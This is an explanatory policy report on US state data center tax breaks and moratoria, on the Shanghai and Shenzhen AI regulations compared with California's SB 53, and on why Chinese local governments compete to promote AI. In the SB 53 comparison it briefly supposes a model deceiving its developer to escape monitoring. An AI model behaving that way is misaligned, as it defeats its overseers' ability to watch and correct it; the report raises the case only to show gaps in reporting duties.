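Public opinion has turned quickly. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a data center in their community, but by 2026 only 35% were, according to polling cited by The Commonwealth Institute. More than a dozen states were cutting or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reported. They have gone about it in different ways:

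- Virginia considered ending its exemption but kept it, and instead taxed data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until mid-2028. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year, less than a third of the exemption's value in 2025.
- In Illinois, where the exemption's value recently reached $1 billion, Governor JB Pritzker announced a two-year suspension in February.
- Washington State stopped exempting replacement servers, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026).
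- Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption.
- Texas may repeal its exemption in 2027. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, proposed this in June, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and the chair of the Senate Finance Committee has promised a bill to reform or repeal it.

New York went further on July 14, when Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. The order pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, but it leaves local permits alone and exempts applications that were already complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is narrower than the account in an Associated Press story, ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), which said that none could be built for up to a year. The pause could also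 last longer than a year, because it ends when the state finishes an environmental review and the order sets no deadline for that, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) points out.

New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with duties for data centers as small as one megawatt. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Hochul had not acted on it by early September and had until December to decide. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. The Rockefeller Institute of Government reports that Mills supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project at a former paper mill.

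Most of the resistance is local. The National League of Cities found at least 76 cities, counties and towns that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban on data centers, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). A Bipartisan Policy Center report counted 54 local moratoriums, according to S&P Global. Some local governments reject individual projects instead. City councils in Arizona unanimously rejected major AI data centers, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

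### Could a construction brake slow frontier AI more than a rule on models?

A restriction on data center construction applies to a site regardless of what its servers will be used for, so it delays computing for banks and hospitals along with computing for frontier AI. It also does nothing about a dangerous model trained elsewhere, whereas a rule on models, such as SB 53, applies to a developer wherever it keeps its servers.

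But pausing data center construction can delay AI development, which SB 53 is not known to have done. Companies whose applications New York has paused cannot get their permits by publishing a document. If enough states and cities paused applications too, developers would have less computing power to train and run models. A 10% cut in national data center investment would remove about three months of growth at Virginia's recent pace, more than the sales tax exemptions add.

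The existing moratoria have probably had a much smaller effect than that. In May, data center projects requesting nearly 12 gigawatts of power were waiting for grid connections in New York, according to the law firm Linklaters, but developers can take many of those projects to other states. Texas and Virginia each had more than 140 data centers under construction in April, and neither has stopped issuing permits. Companies that run short of computing power can also prioritize their frontier models and cut back less valuable work. A serious slowdown would probably require restrictions in several of the largest markets at once.

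Construction limits also have a better chance of surviving federal opposition. States and cities have long controlled land use, and a pause based on electricity supply resembles the limits on nuclear plants that the Supreme Court let California keep in 1983. Trump's December 2025 order largely spared state rules on data centers, with an exception for general permitting reforms. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* warns that Washington could use such reforms to override local decisions.

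A few politicians want to use limits on construction to influence AI itself. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt new data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI's dangers, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. But New York's order calls for a review of energy, water, air quality and noise, so construction can resume once officials have settled those questions, even if the models are no safer.

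### Do states care more about promotion or restraint?

The best systematic evidence on states' aims comes from Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*. They searched every state for AI committees set up by the legislature or governor and found them in 31. Eighteen of these committees had published reports, dated 2020 to 2025. The researchers coded each committee's stated motivations, then scored how thoroughly its report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. A report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial discussion.

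The 18 reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. For government services, they together scored 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, the scores were 23 and 17, and no report mentioned risks in agriculture. The gap across all areas was statistically significant.

The committees' stated motivations look more cautious. Fifteen of the 18 wanted responsible governance, 11 wanted economic growth, and 10 wanted to improve government operations. The scoring may also understate their concern about risk, because the reports often discussed problems such as bias and misinformation without tying them to an area like health.

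Few of the committees discussed the dangers that the frontier laws address. Only 13% of their reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research literature that Migineishvili and colleagues used as a baseline. Some gap was inevitable, because the works in that literature were chosen for classifying AI risks. None of the committreports discussed AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

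The study covers what committees wrote, which can differ from what legislatures later do. California's report dates from 2023, two years before SB 53, and Illinois's from 2024, two years before its frontier law. New York is not in the sample.

### California and New York do both

California's SB 53 promotes AI through its plan for CalCompute and restrains it through safety duties. The state's 2023 report had already set out the economic aim of "creating the demand for businesses to locate and hire here in California."

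New York Governor Kathy Hochul has both promoted and restricted AI. She launched the state computing project Empire AI, signed the RAISE Act and then paused permits for large data centers. The pause holds up private projects but exempts Empire AI.

A state can want an AI industry and still object to catastrophic risks or higher electricity bills, and some states both promote AI and restrain it. Illinois has the strictest of the three frontier laws and one of the most expensive data center exemptions. Texas has no frontier law, but it may repeal an exemption that has helped make it a center of the AI boom.

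So far, the states have put far more money into promoting AI than their frontier laws have cost developers. The Texas and Virginia exemptions alone are worth more than $3 billion a year, while SB 53 probably costs a large developer no more than about $10 million a year.

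## What do the Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations do?

Shanghai's and Shenzhen's AI regulations direct city officials to provide AI companies with computing power, data, customers and money. They also ban some harmful uses of AI and call for closer supervision of high-risk products. But neither regulation sets a fine of its own, addresses catastrophic risk or limits the training of large models.

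The standing committee of Shenzhen's people's congress passed the city's AI regulation on August 30, 2022, and it took effect on November 1. Shanghai's standing committee passed its regulation on September 22, but it took effect earlier, on October 1.

Both regulations put growth first. Article 1 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states the aim of building a world-class AI cluster. Shenzhen's Article 1 also mentions the industry's "orderly development". The official explanation of the Shenzhen regulation, translated by Georgetown University's CSET in *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), describes the approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation."

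Shenzhen was also carrying out an assignment from Beijing. In October 2020, the central offices of the Party and the State Council told the city to take the lead in exploring emerging fields such as AI and self-driving cars. The official explanation cites this instruction as a reason to use the special economic zone's legislative power, which lets Shenzhen depart from national law.

### The main overseer is also the promoter

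Article 6 of each regulation puts the city's industry department in charge of AI. In Shanghai, the department of economy and informatization is responsible for planning, promoting and overseeing the AI industry. In Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Information Technology must implement, coordinate and supervise the industry's development.

The same departments help fund the companies they oversee. Under its own 2026 rules (深圳市工业和信息化局, 2026), Shenzhen's bureau accepts and reviews applications for AI subsidies and arranges the payments. In Shanghai, the head of the economy and informatization commission announced in May 2026 that the city would spend another 1 billion yuan (about $146 million) a year on AI companies, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026).

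Officials who are responsible for both the AI industry's growth and its safety have a conflict of interest, because a strict safety decision can make their own results look worse. The US had a similar arrangement for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission to separate promotion from safety regulation. In California, by contrast, neither the emergency office nor the Attorney General is responsible for growing the AI industry.

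The industry departments share control with other departments. Shanghai's Article 6 makes the city's cyberspace department responsible for online content and its market regulator responsible for product quality. Shenzhen's Article 6 also gives other departments responsibility within their own fields. But neither regulation creates an AI safety agency independent of the industry department.

### How the cities help AI companies

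Many small companies cannot afford the computing power to train AI models. Article 13 of Shanghai's AI regulation requires city departments to promote public computing platforms and ensure that small and medium-sized companies have access. The city can also award computing power to projects it wants to support. Article 32 gives important AI projects priority for electricity connections and energy quotas, and allows officials to offer them favorable terms on land use and building height.

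Shenzhen relies more on other organizations to provide computing power. Article 34 encourages universities and companies to build and share computing facilities, and to use existing ones such as the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. The article's stated aims include cutting companies' costs and shortening their development cycles.

Shanghai's Article 18 requires the city to publish a regularly updated list of open government data and to supply more of this data to AI companies, including data on public health and self-driving. Shenzhen's Articles 29 to 32 call for a public data platform with a shared directory and encourage companies to build AI products with the data. Shenzhen's Article 33 generally requires AI companies to remove identifying details from personal data before they pass it to others.

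By 2026, Shanghai had China's first public platform for AI training data and about 10% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to an official quoted in *Shanghai aims to 'unlock' big ideas of AI* (Wang, 2026). But Shanghai was already a major technology center in 2022, so this does not show how much the regulation contributed.

Article 46 of Shanghai's regulations requires government departments, public institutions and state-owned companies to take the lead in buying and using AI from a list of demonstration applications. Article 47 lets government buyers, with approval, skip public bidding for an innovative product even if the purchase is large enough to normally require it. This can quickly give a new company its first large customer, but it also removes some of the competition that would help the city find out whether a rival product works better.

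Shenzhen's Article 38 likewise requires public bodies to lead in using AI and promotes its use in the courts. Under Article 43, the city regularly publishes a list of tasks it wants AI for and invites companies to propose solutions. Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) describes an "AI-powered court system", robot janitors and the nation's first AI bureau.

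Articles 31 and 33 of Shanghai's regulations provide for special funds, help with loan interest, government-backed investment and support for companies that want to list on the stock market. Article 34 offers sought-after AI specialists help with housing, their children's schooling and household registration, which is valuable because Shanghai restricts who may register permanently.

Shenzhen offers similar help under Articles 54 and 55, including loan guarantees for startups. Article 21 also allows an unusual form of research funding, in which the city can let several teams start on the same project with very different technical approaches, then divide the money according to how well they do.

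Shenzhen's Article 44 allows companies to test low-risk AI products before any national or local standard exists, if the products meet an advanced international standard. The article excludes areas involving national security, the public interest or people's physical safety. Shanghai's Article 65 promotes trials of low- and medium-risk products, with disclosure beforehand and control afterward. It also directs officials to explore regulatory sandboxes, which Utah and Texas already use.

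Many articles in the two regulations only require officials to "support", "encourage" or "explore" something, so their effect depends on later budgets and programs. Neither regulation guarantees a company a particular amount of money or computing power. Still, the regulations give every department a legal reason to help the industry, and an official who wants to approve an unusual purchase or trial can cite a specific article.

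### How the regulations loosen enforcement

Article 65 of Shanghai's AI regulation allows city departments to draw up a list of minor violations in AI development that they will not punish. Officials would instead criticize the company, give it guidance or call it in for a meeting. Unlike the Texas sandbox, which protects only approved companies, Shanghai's list could cover a class of violations across the industry.

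How much this matters depends on what the city puts on the list. Forgiving a late filing would save companies some trouble with little danger to the public, but forgiving the misuse of personal data would be more serious. Article 65 does not define "minor". The departments must write the list in accordance with the law, however, so they presumably cannot waive a penalty that national law makes mandatory.

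Article 9 encourages any AI innovation that national or city rules do not explicitly prohibit. Under the same article, the industry department should also explore a *negative list* for AI research and applications. A negative list names prohibited or restricted activities and allows all others, so companies do not have to wait for officials to approve each new idea.

A negative list could also slow AI development, because the city could in principle put a dangerous kind of research on it. This is one of the few provisions in either regulation that could apply to AI before it becomes a product. But Article 9 sets no deadline for the list and does not specify what should go on it.

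Article 10 of the Shenzhen regulations calls for "inclusive and prudent supervision" on the principle of encouraging innovation. In Chinese regulatory policy, this phrase usually means letting a new industry develop and intervening once its problems become clearer. That can be sensible for a shopping assistant, whose mistakes are easy to correct, but it is a poor approach to a system whose first serious failure could kill many people. Article 10 partly accounts for this difference by also requiring different levels of supervision for different kinds of AI.

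### How the regulations restrain companies

The rules for high-risk AI are potentially the strongest restraints. Shanghai's Article 65 requires the city to keep a list of high-risk products and services and review whether they comply with the rules, considering whether each is necessary, legitimate and controllable. Shenzhen's Article 66 requires advance assessments and risk warnings for high-risk uses of AI, while low- and medium-risk uses need only disclosure beforehand and tracking afterward.

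On paper, this goes further than SB 53, which does not require officials to review anything before a release. But neither Chinese regulation defines "high-risk" or specifies what happens if a product fails its review, so a company cannot tell from either text whether its product needs a review or whether officials could keep it off the market. Both regulations leave the detailed procedures to separate measures by the city government.

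Both cities' regulations provide for an ethics committee. Under Article 66, Shanghai's committee of experts drafts guidelines, advises the government and assesses potential risks in areas such as health and public safety. Shenzhen's committee has a somewhat stronger role because Article 65 also lets it supervise companies' compliance with ethical and safety norms. But the industry bureau handles the Shenzhen committee's daily work, so the conflict of interest recurs. Neither committee has an express power to fine a company or stop a product.

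Shenzhen also places some duties directly on companies:

- Under Article 69, they must train their AI staff in ethics and safety risks.
- Under Article 71, they must explain their algorithms in terms the public can understand if they are used in public decisions or in commercial services that affect the public interest. Shanghai's Article 16 only encourages companies to do this.
- Under Article 72, they must assess how their products could harm national interests, public security, commercial order or individual rights. They do not have to publish the assessment or send it to the city.

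Shanghai's Article 67 and Shenzhen's Article 72 prohibit companies from offering products that endanger national security, violate privacy or discriminate by race, sex or religion. Companies also may not use algorithms to cheat consumers, for example by charging some customers more based on their past behavior. Shanghai also bans products that discriminate by age or occupation, and its Article 69 bars employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI to hire or promote people.

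These bans cover many everyday harms that SB 53 does not, but they add little to the penalties a company already faces. Article 72 of Shenzhen's regulation refers violations to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) has no penalty chapter, and its Article 64 leaves inspections to the "relevant departments". It is unclear whether anyone can fine a company for breaking a ban that has no counterpart in national law.

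### Do they cover catastrophic risk or the training of large models?

Neither regulation mentions catastrophic risk or sets a computing-power threshold like the one in SB 53. Both cities adopted their regulations before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, when few legislators anywhere were thinking about large general-purpose models.

The bans on endangering national or public security could cover a model that helps someone build a weapon. But they apply to *providing* a product or service, so a company that trained such a model and used it only internally might not violate them. Shenzhen's duty to assess risks is also about the effects of products and services. SB 53, by comparison, covers internal use.

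Where the Shanghai regulation mentions model training, it mostly supports it. Article 17, for example, promotes better datasets. Article 16 also calls for officials to explore a filing system for models that have already been tested and evaluated, with attention to their training and data. The article does not require companies to file anything, though a mandatory system could have given the city a lot of information about what developers were building.

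### A medical AI company in both cities

In Shanghai, a company with software that looks for early signs of cancer in lung scans could apply for public computing power to improve it and for any suitable health data the city had opened. The company might also get a grant or a cheaper loan. City officials would then guide the company through registering the software as a medical device and support its entry into the national fast track for innovative devices, as Article 45 provides.

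Once the software had national approval, public hospitals could buy it from the city's list of demonstration applications, perhaps without open bidding. Article 45 also supports experiments with how hospitals charge for such tools, which matters because hospitals might not use software they cannot bill for.

The company would also face some restraints. The city might list the software as high-risk and review it, and the ethics committee could assess its dangers. If the software wrongly denied older patients further tests because of their age, the company could violate Article 67, but any penalty would have to come from another law.

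In Shenzhen, the company probably could not use the shortcut for products without standards, because a missed cancer affects people's physical safety. Article 46 would help it in a different way, by encouraging hospitals to accept one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials. If the company ran a trial at five hospitals, one review might replace five. The article also allows the company to use inspection reports from third-party laboratories that national authorities recognize. The company would also have to assess the software's risks itself and perhaps explain to the public how the software works.

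In both cities, the local regulation would help the company get its product into hospitals sooner, but the product would still need national approval. The approval stage is also the clearest point at which an official could refuse the product.

### Shenzhen's stricter rules for self-driving cars

If the company made self-driving cars instead, it would face a much stricter local law. Shenzhen passed a separate regulation for these cars in June 2022 and amended it in May 2026. The amended text, in the city government's gazette, 深圳市人民政府 (2026), has been in force since July 1, 2026.

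The company would have to apply to the city and get temporary license plates from the traffic police before testing a car on public roads (Article 13). If it tested without permission, the police could seize the car and fine the company 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $73,000 (Article 56).

To sell the car in Shenzhen, the company would need to get it onto the national list of approved vehicles or the city's own list (Article 20). For the city's list, officials would review the application and an approved laboratory would test the car. The officials could then restrict where and how people use it. The car would also have to send safety data to a government platform. If the company later confirmed a defect that endangered people, Article 33 would require it to stop production and sales immediately and recall the cars.

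The fines for unauthorized sales grow with the number of cars sold. If the company sold 100 unlisted cars for 200,000 yuan each, the city would confiscate them and fine the company three to five times their value, or 60 to 100 million yuan (about $9 million to $15 million). Even the smaller fine is almost nine times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

Shenzhen's vehicle regulation can slow development because it requires approval before release and a halt when something goes wrong. It also includes penalties, which the city's legislature could have written into the AI regulation two months later. But the contrast between the two regulations is partly about products and models rather than China and the US. California also requires permits for self-driving cars but not for frontier models.

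Even the vehicle regulation speeds up AI in some ways. A manufacturer can sell a car in Shenzhen if it is on the city's own list, without waiting for Beijing to add it to the national one. The 2026 amendment also lets the city explore opening all its roads to tests and running commercial trials, and it supports testing cars of the same model in batches.

### Which other places have passed AI regulations?

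Neither Shanghai nor Shenzhen appears to have amended its AI regulation since 2022. The official Chinese text of Shanghai's regulation, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (上海市人大常委会, 2022), showed only the original adoption date on the city government's website in December 2024.

Other places took longer to act, but several passed rules within about a year:

- **Hangzhou** passed a regulation on *embodied* AI, meaning AI in a physical body such as a robot, in December 2025. It took effect on May 1, 2026. According to *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025), the city has more than half of China's market for humanoid robots, and the regulation encourages trials and government purchases. Legislators finished it in less than a year, which *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026) calls unusually fast.
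- **Chengdu's** city government issued AI promotion measures that took effect on September 1, 2026. An official told 刘 (2026), in *全国首个人工智能地方政府规章《成都市促进人工智能产业发展办法》正式实施*, that the city chose a government rule over a local regulation because it is easier to revise as the technology changes. After two years, the city can ask to turn it into a regulation.
- **Chongqing** passed a regulation to promote connected and self-driving vehicles in September 2026, and it took effect on November 1. It covers infrastructure and safety as well as support for the industry, according to 上游新闻's *《重庆市智能网联汽车发展促进条例》11月1日起施行* (2026).
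- **Suzhou's** AI regulation took effect on December 1, 2026, after Jiangsu province approved it. It has 61 articles, and 陈 and 许 (2026), in *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台*, report that it is the first in the country to support "one-person companies", businesses that a single founder runs with the help of AI.

Other provinces and cities were also preparing AI regulations in 2026. Jiangsu's legislature considered a provincial AI regulation in July, and Xiamen's took up a draft for its special economic zone in August. Hangzhou published a draft on the wider AI industry for comment in July, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly review. Beijing's city legislature had planned an AI industry regulation for 2026, according to *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations* (2026).

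Newer drafts elsewhere borrow from the Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations. Jiangsu based its definition of the AI industry on theirs because no national law defined it, according to 新华日报's *词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). The province's industry chief told legislators that companies found computing too expensive, data hard to get and skilled people hard to keep, and the draft is mainly meant to solve those problems. Xiamen's draft repeats Shenzhen's "inclusive and prudent" formula and would place AI specialists in government offices and industrial parks to help plan projects, according to 蔡's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审 着力构建全链条制度保障体系* (2026).

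Chinese cities and provinces have mostly copied ways to promote AI, whereas New York and Illinois copied safety duties from California. The Chinese texts do include safety provisions. Jiangsu's draft, for instance, calls for a rapid-response safety system and action against new crimes that use AI. But there is no sign that any of the newer regulations or drafts requires developers to get a license for a large model or to report dangerous incidents. Shenzhen's vehicle regulation remains the clearest case of a stricter local duty.

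### How do the two regulations compare with SB 53?

| | Shanghai | Shenzhen | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Grow the AI industry | Grow the AI industry | Manage catastrophic risks from frontier models |
| Main overseer | Economy and informatization department | Industry and Information Technology Bureau | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General |
| Safety duties before release | Compliance review of high-risk products, which the text does not define | Company's own risk assessment; advance assessment of high-risk uses, which the text does not define | Published safety framework for large developers; transparency report for all frontier developers |
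| Duty to report serious incidents | No | No | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties | None of its own | None of its own; refers to national laws | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| Support for computing | Public platforms, with access for smaller companies | Shared facilities and existing supercomputers | Plan for CalCompute, without funding |

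SB 53 covers a handful of developers and a few extreme dangers, while the Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations apply to the whole AI industry in each city. For example, both cities have bans that cover charging a customer more because an algorithm profiled her, which SB 53 does not address.

SB 53 is stricter on frontier AI than the Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations because its duties are specific and backed by a fine. If a developer in either city discovered that its model was deceiving it to escape monitoring, the local regulation would not require the developer to tell anyone, so any such duty would have to come from national rules.

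## Why do Chinese local governments compete to promote AI, and does it work?

Chinese local governments compete to promote AI because Beijing has made it a national goal, local budgets pay for most public programs, and a successful AI industry brings local governments tax revenue and Beijing's approval. The competition probably gets more companies to use AI. There is much less evidence that it speeds up the development of frontier models, and some of the money is wasted.

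### How a national goal becomes a local subsidy

Beijing usually starts with a broad goal. For AI, the State Council set one in its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. Under Xi Jinping, according to Tsai and Lin's *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, a central document then tends to authorize local governments to write their own policies in the direction Beijing has chosen. Local governments later report back on how those policies worked.

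Local governments pay for most of this. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011) reports that they accounted for about 70% of China's public spending in the early 2000s. The share at the time was 46% in the United States and 38% in Russia, both federal countries. China's share has since risen above 80%. Chinese local governments also influence or control land, energy and finance, so a mayor who wants an AI industrial park can often build one without waiting for money from Beijing.

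Local officials also expect their superiors to judge them on results. Beijing picks provincial leaders, and the provinces pick most city leaders. According to Xu, Beijing rotated governors in 80% of provinces between 1978 and 2005. An official who hopes for a better post has reason to show progress on the leadership's current priorities.

Finally, a policy that seems to work can spread. VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy* traced new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 by finding the first government body to use each one's keywords. About 80% of the ideas began locally. Of those, about two-thirds spread to several other cities within three years, and Beijing turned nearly a quarter into national pilots or directives. Out of 100 new ideas, then, about 53 began in one place and spread to others, and just under 20 went from a local government to national policy. (The first government to use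 a term in writing did not necessarily invent the policy, so 80% may overstate local initiative.)

### How much freedom do local governments have?

Scholars agree that Chinese local governments have a lot of economic power. They disagree about whether anything stops Beijing from taking it back.

The most optimistic account is by Weingast, Qian and Montinola (1994), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*. They argue that China had developed part of a "market-preserving federalism", a system in which competition between local governments protects markets from political interference. The full version has five conditions:

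- There are at least two levels of government.
- Each level has its own area of authority.
- Durable limits stop the national government from taking local powers away at will.
- Local governments have the main responsibility for their economies, inside a common national market.
- Governments that overspend cannot count on a bailout or print money to cover the gap.

Under these conditions, a local government that burdens its companies hurts itself, because competitors elsewhere have lower costs, and capital and skilled workers move away. If Hangzhou alone required expensive safety tests for new AI models, developers could move to Shenzhen. In the theory, this pressure is an advantage because it discourages bad regulation, but it also discourages useful safety rules.

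Weingast and his coauthors acknowledged that China fell short of the full model, because some local governments blocked goods from other regions and nothing had made the division of power permanent. Xu's figures show that the local share of government revenue fell from 78% in 1993 to 44% in 1994, when Beijing introduced a new system for dividing taxes. The local share of spending hardly changed, so local governments kept their responsibilities but lost much of the revenue that had paid for them. This suggests that the limits on Beijing were not very durable.

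Xu calls the Chinese system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism". Local governments run most of the economy, and they can start, negotiate, divert and sometimes resist policies. But Xu argues that China is not a federal state in law or in practice, because Beijing grants local governments their powers and controls their leaders' careers.

Each Chinese region has its own mix of industry, agriculture and finance, so provinces can experiment with reforms, and a failure in one does little damage to the others. The Soviet Union instead ran its economy through specialized national ministries. Xu finds that almost all of China's successful reforms over three decades began as local experiments.

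The same system can lead officials to neglect goals that Beijing does not reward, or to sacrifice them to get ahead on the ones it does. The worst case was the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s, when local leaders competed to exceed production targets and exaggerated their results. Xu estimates that the resulting famine killed about 40 million people. Nothing comparable is happening with AI, but the incentive problem is similar. AI companies are easier to count than avoided accidents, so a system that rewards visible results will tend to favor promotion over safety.

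Heilmann's *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) focuses on how local trials become national policy. In his account, local governments can legitimately try new ideas while Beijing keeps ultimate control. This is compatible with Xu's theory, which focuses more on why officials take part.

Local governments may now have less choice about whether to experiment with policy. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* studies two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment and argues that pressure from Beijing under Xi has made experimentation an immediate obligation. Two cases are limited evidence, and neither concerned AI. But if the pattern is general, some cities will produce an AI plan because they have to, even if they have no particular strength in AI.

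Xu's account seems to fit AI best. Shenzhen has more freedom to spend and legislate than a simple chain of command would allow, but Beijing can take that freedom away.

### Do officials win promotion by competing?

A popular explanation for local competition is the *promotion tournament*, in which officials at the same level compete on economic growth and those whose areas grow fastest are promoted. If this theory is right, a mayor would promote AI to grow the local economy and earn a better job.

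The evidence that economic growth earns local officials promotion is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (Wiebe, 2021) found no correlation between growth and promotion in its data on the leaders of prefectures, the level of government between province and county. For provincial leaders, some studies have found that growth helps, while others have found that ties to central leaders matter and growth does not.

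If local officials are competing for promotion, they should try harder when more posts are open or when they have a better chance of getting one. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour* tested this using data on city governments' spending and borrowing from 2000 to 2015 and found no significant effect.

Beijing may also be trying to reward performance without being able to measure it. *The Limits of Meritocracy* found that mayors' self-reported results in enforcing the one-child policy predicted their promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. AI programs also tempt mayors to overstate their success, since a mayor can announce a large computing cluster long before anyone knows whether companies will use it.

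None of these studies covers AI policy, and Beijing may weigh AI results more heavily today than it weighed general growth before 2015. But local governments would have reasons to compete even if AI results did not affect promotion. Successful companies pay taxes and employ people. Officials who ignore a national priority also risk trouble with their superiors, which can matter even to those with no realistic hope of promotion. These motives probably explain more of the competition than a promotion tournament does.

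### What cities now offer

Many cities give out *computing vouchers*, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shenzhen's December 2024 measures offer up to 500 million yuan a year (about $73 million) in vouchers for training models, plus smaller amounts for buying data and using other companies' models. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, plus 300 million for using models and 100 million for data. Hangzhou's 2024–2026 plan allows up to 250 million yuan a year in computing vouchers.

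It is not clear that Chinese cities subsidize computing more heavily than US states do. Shenzhen's yearly budget for training vouchers is about 4% of the value of Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers in fiscal year 2025. The two are not equivalent, because Virginia's exemption goes to data centers of all kinds, while Shenzhen's vouchers go to AI developers.

Cities put larger sums into investment funds. In 2025, Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) fund for AI and robotics. Unlike a voucher, a fund buys shares in companies, so the city may recover its money or make a profit. But officials may choose companies for political reasons, or keep funding a failing one because closing it would be embarrassing.

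Tax relief is another common tool. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025) quotes a policy that lets companies deduct 175% of their research spending in core technologies such as AI. A company that spends 10 million yuan can deduct 17.5 million. At China's standard corporate tax rate of 25%, the extra 7.5 million deduction saves it almost 1.9 million yuan. A startup that is not yet profitable gains nothing immediately, which is one reason cities also offer vouchers and cheap office space.

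Some local governments also pay developers a bonus for completing the national registration required for public chatbots. Registration can delay a product, but the bonus gives developers a reason to register quickly.

### What happens when researchers count AI policies?

Two studies have counted provincial AI policies and compared the counts with what companies did. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, counted 1,343 policies from 2016 to 2022 and studied more than 3,000 publicly listed companies. Wang and Wu counted 3,231 policies from 2011 to 2020 and studied about 1,800 startups.

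Wang and Wu's total is much larger partly because they searched government websites, while Zeng and colleagues searched a legal database at Peking University. Both searched for AI-related keywords, so a policy that creates a large investment fund counts the same as one that merely encourages companies to use AI.

Both studies were designed to measure how AI affects companies, not to evaluate the policies. That effect is hard to measure because well-managed companies may both invest more in AI and perform better for other reasons. An *instrumental variable* can help. This is something outside the company that affects its performance only by changing how much it invests in AI. Both studies used the number of AI policies in a company's province as the instrumental variable.

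The researchers first estimate how much a company's AI investment rises when its province has more AI policies. They then use only that policy-driven part of the investment to estimate how AI affects performance. The first estimate matters more here because it bears on whether local promotion works.

Zeng and colleagues found that listed companies' AI capability rose after their provinces adopted more AI policies. The estimate was 0.0206 (standard error 0.0088), which is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the paper's text gives the level as 1%.

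The policies seem to influence listed companies only weakly. If the policy measure rises by one standard deviation (a typical difference between observations), the estimate implies that a company's AI capability rises by about 0.04 standard deviations the next year. The instrument scored about 8 on a standard test of its strength, and researchers often want at least 10, so the second-stage results are less reliable.

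The first stage in Wang and Wu's study of startups looks far stronger, with test values above 600. But the test combines the policy instrument with a second one, news reports about other companies in the same industry adopting AI, so it does not show how much the policies contributed. Startups might be imitating their competitors rather than responding to the policies.

Another problem is that the studies' measures of AI may go up when a subsidy persuades a company to call itself an AI company, even if it uses no more AI than before. Zeng and colleagues combine AI-related words in annual reports, AI skills in job advertisements and the value of AI-related assets, which they identify with keywords that include "computer" and "website". Wang and Wu use job advertisements, social media posts and news reports.

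Both papers argue that local incentives often surprise companies, and both report that the policies do not predict performance among companies without AI. These points support the view that the policies affect company performance, but they do not rule out that companies partly cause the policies. A province may pass many AI policies because its technology companies are already growing.

Even if the estimates are right, we can learn almost nothing from them about frontier models. The typical company in these samples uses AI to improve its products or operations, and very few companies anywhere train models near the frontier. The data also end in 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT set off the race to build large language models in China. To study frontier development, researchers would need to know which developers received local support, how much computing power it gave them, and whether their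 models came out earlier or performed better as a result. With so few frontier developers, even good data might not give a clear answer.

### Where the money goes to waste

Duplication is an old problem in Chinese industrial policy. Weingast and his coauthors report that in the 1980s China had more than 100 color television assembly lines, at least one in every province. The number of companies making cars rose from 58 to 116 by 1987. Some duplication is useful, because nobody knows in advance which company will succeed. But a province that protects its own weak producer prevents the competition that would reveal the best one.

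AI data centers have followed a similar course. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the new ones stood unused, citing Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. Demand for AI has grown since then, so some of this capacity may now be in use. The idle capacity still shows how local governments and investors can build for a national priority without enough customers. Beijing has since tried to curb duplicate projects.

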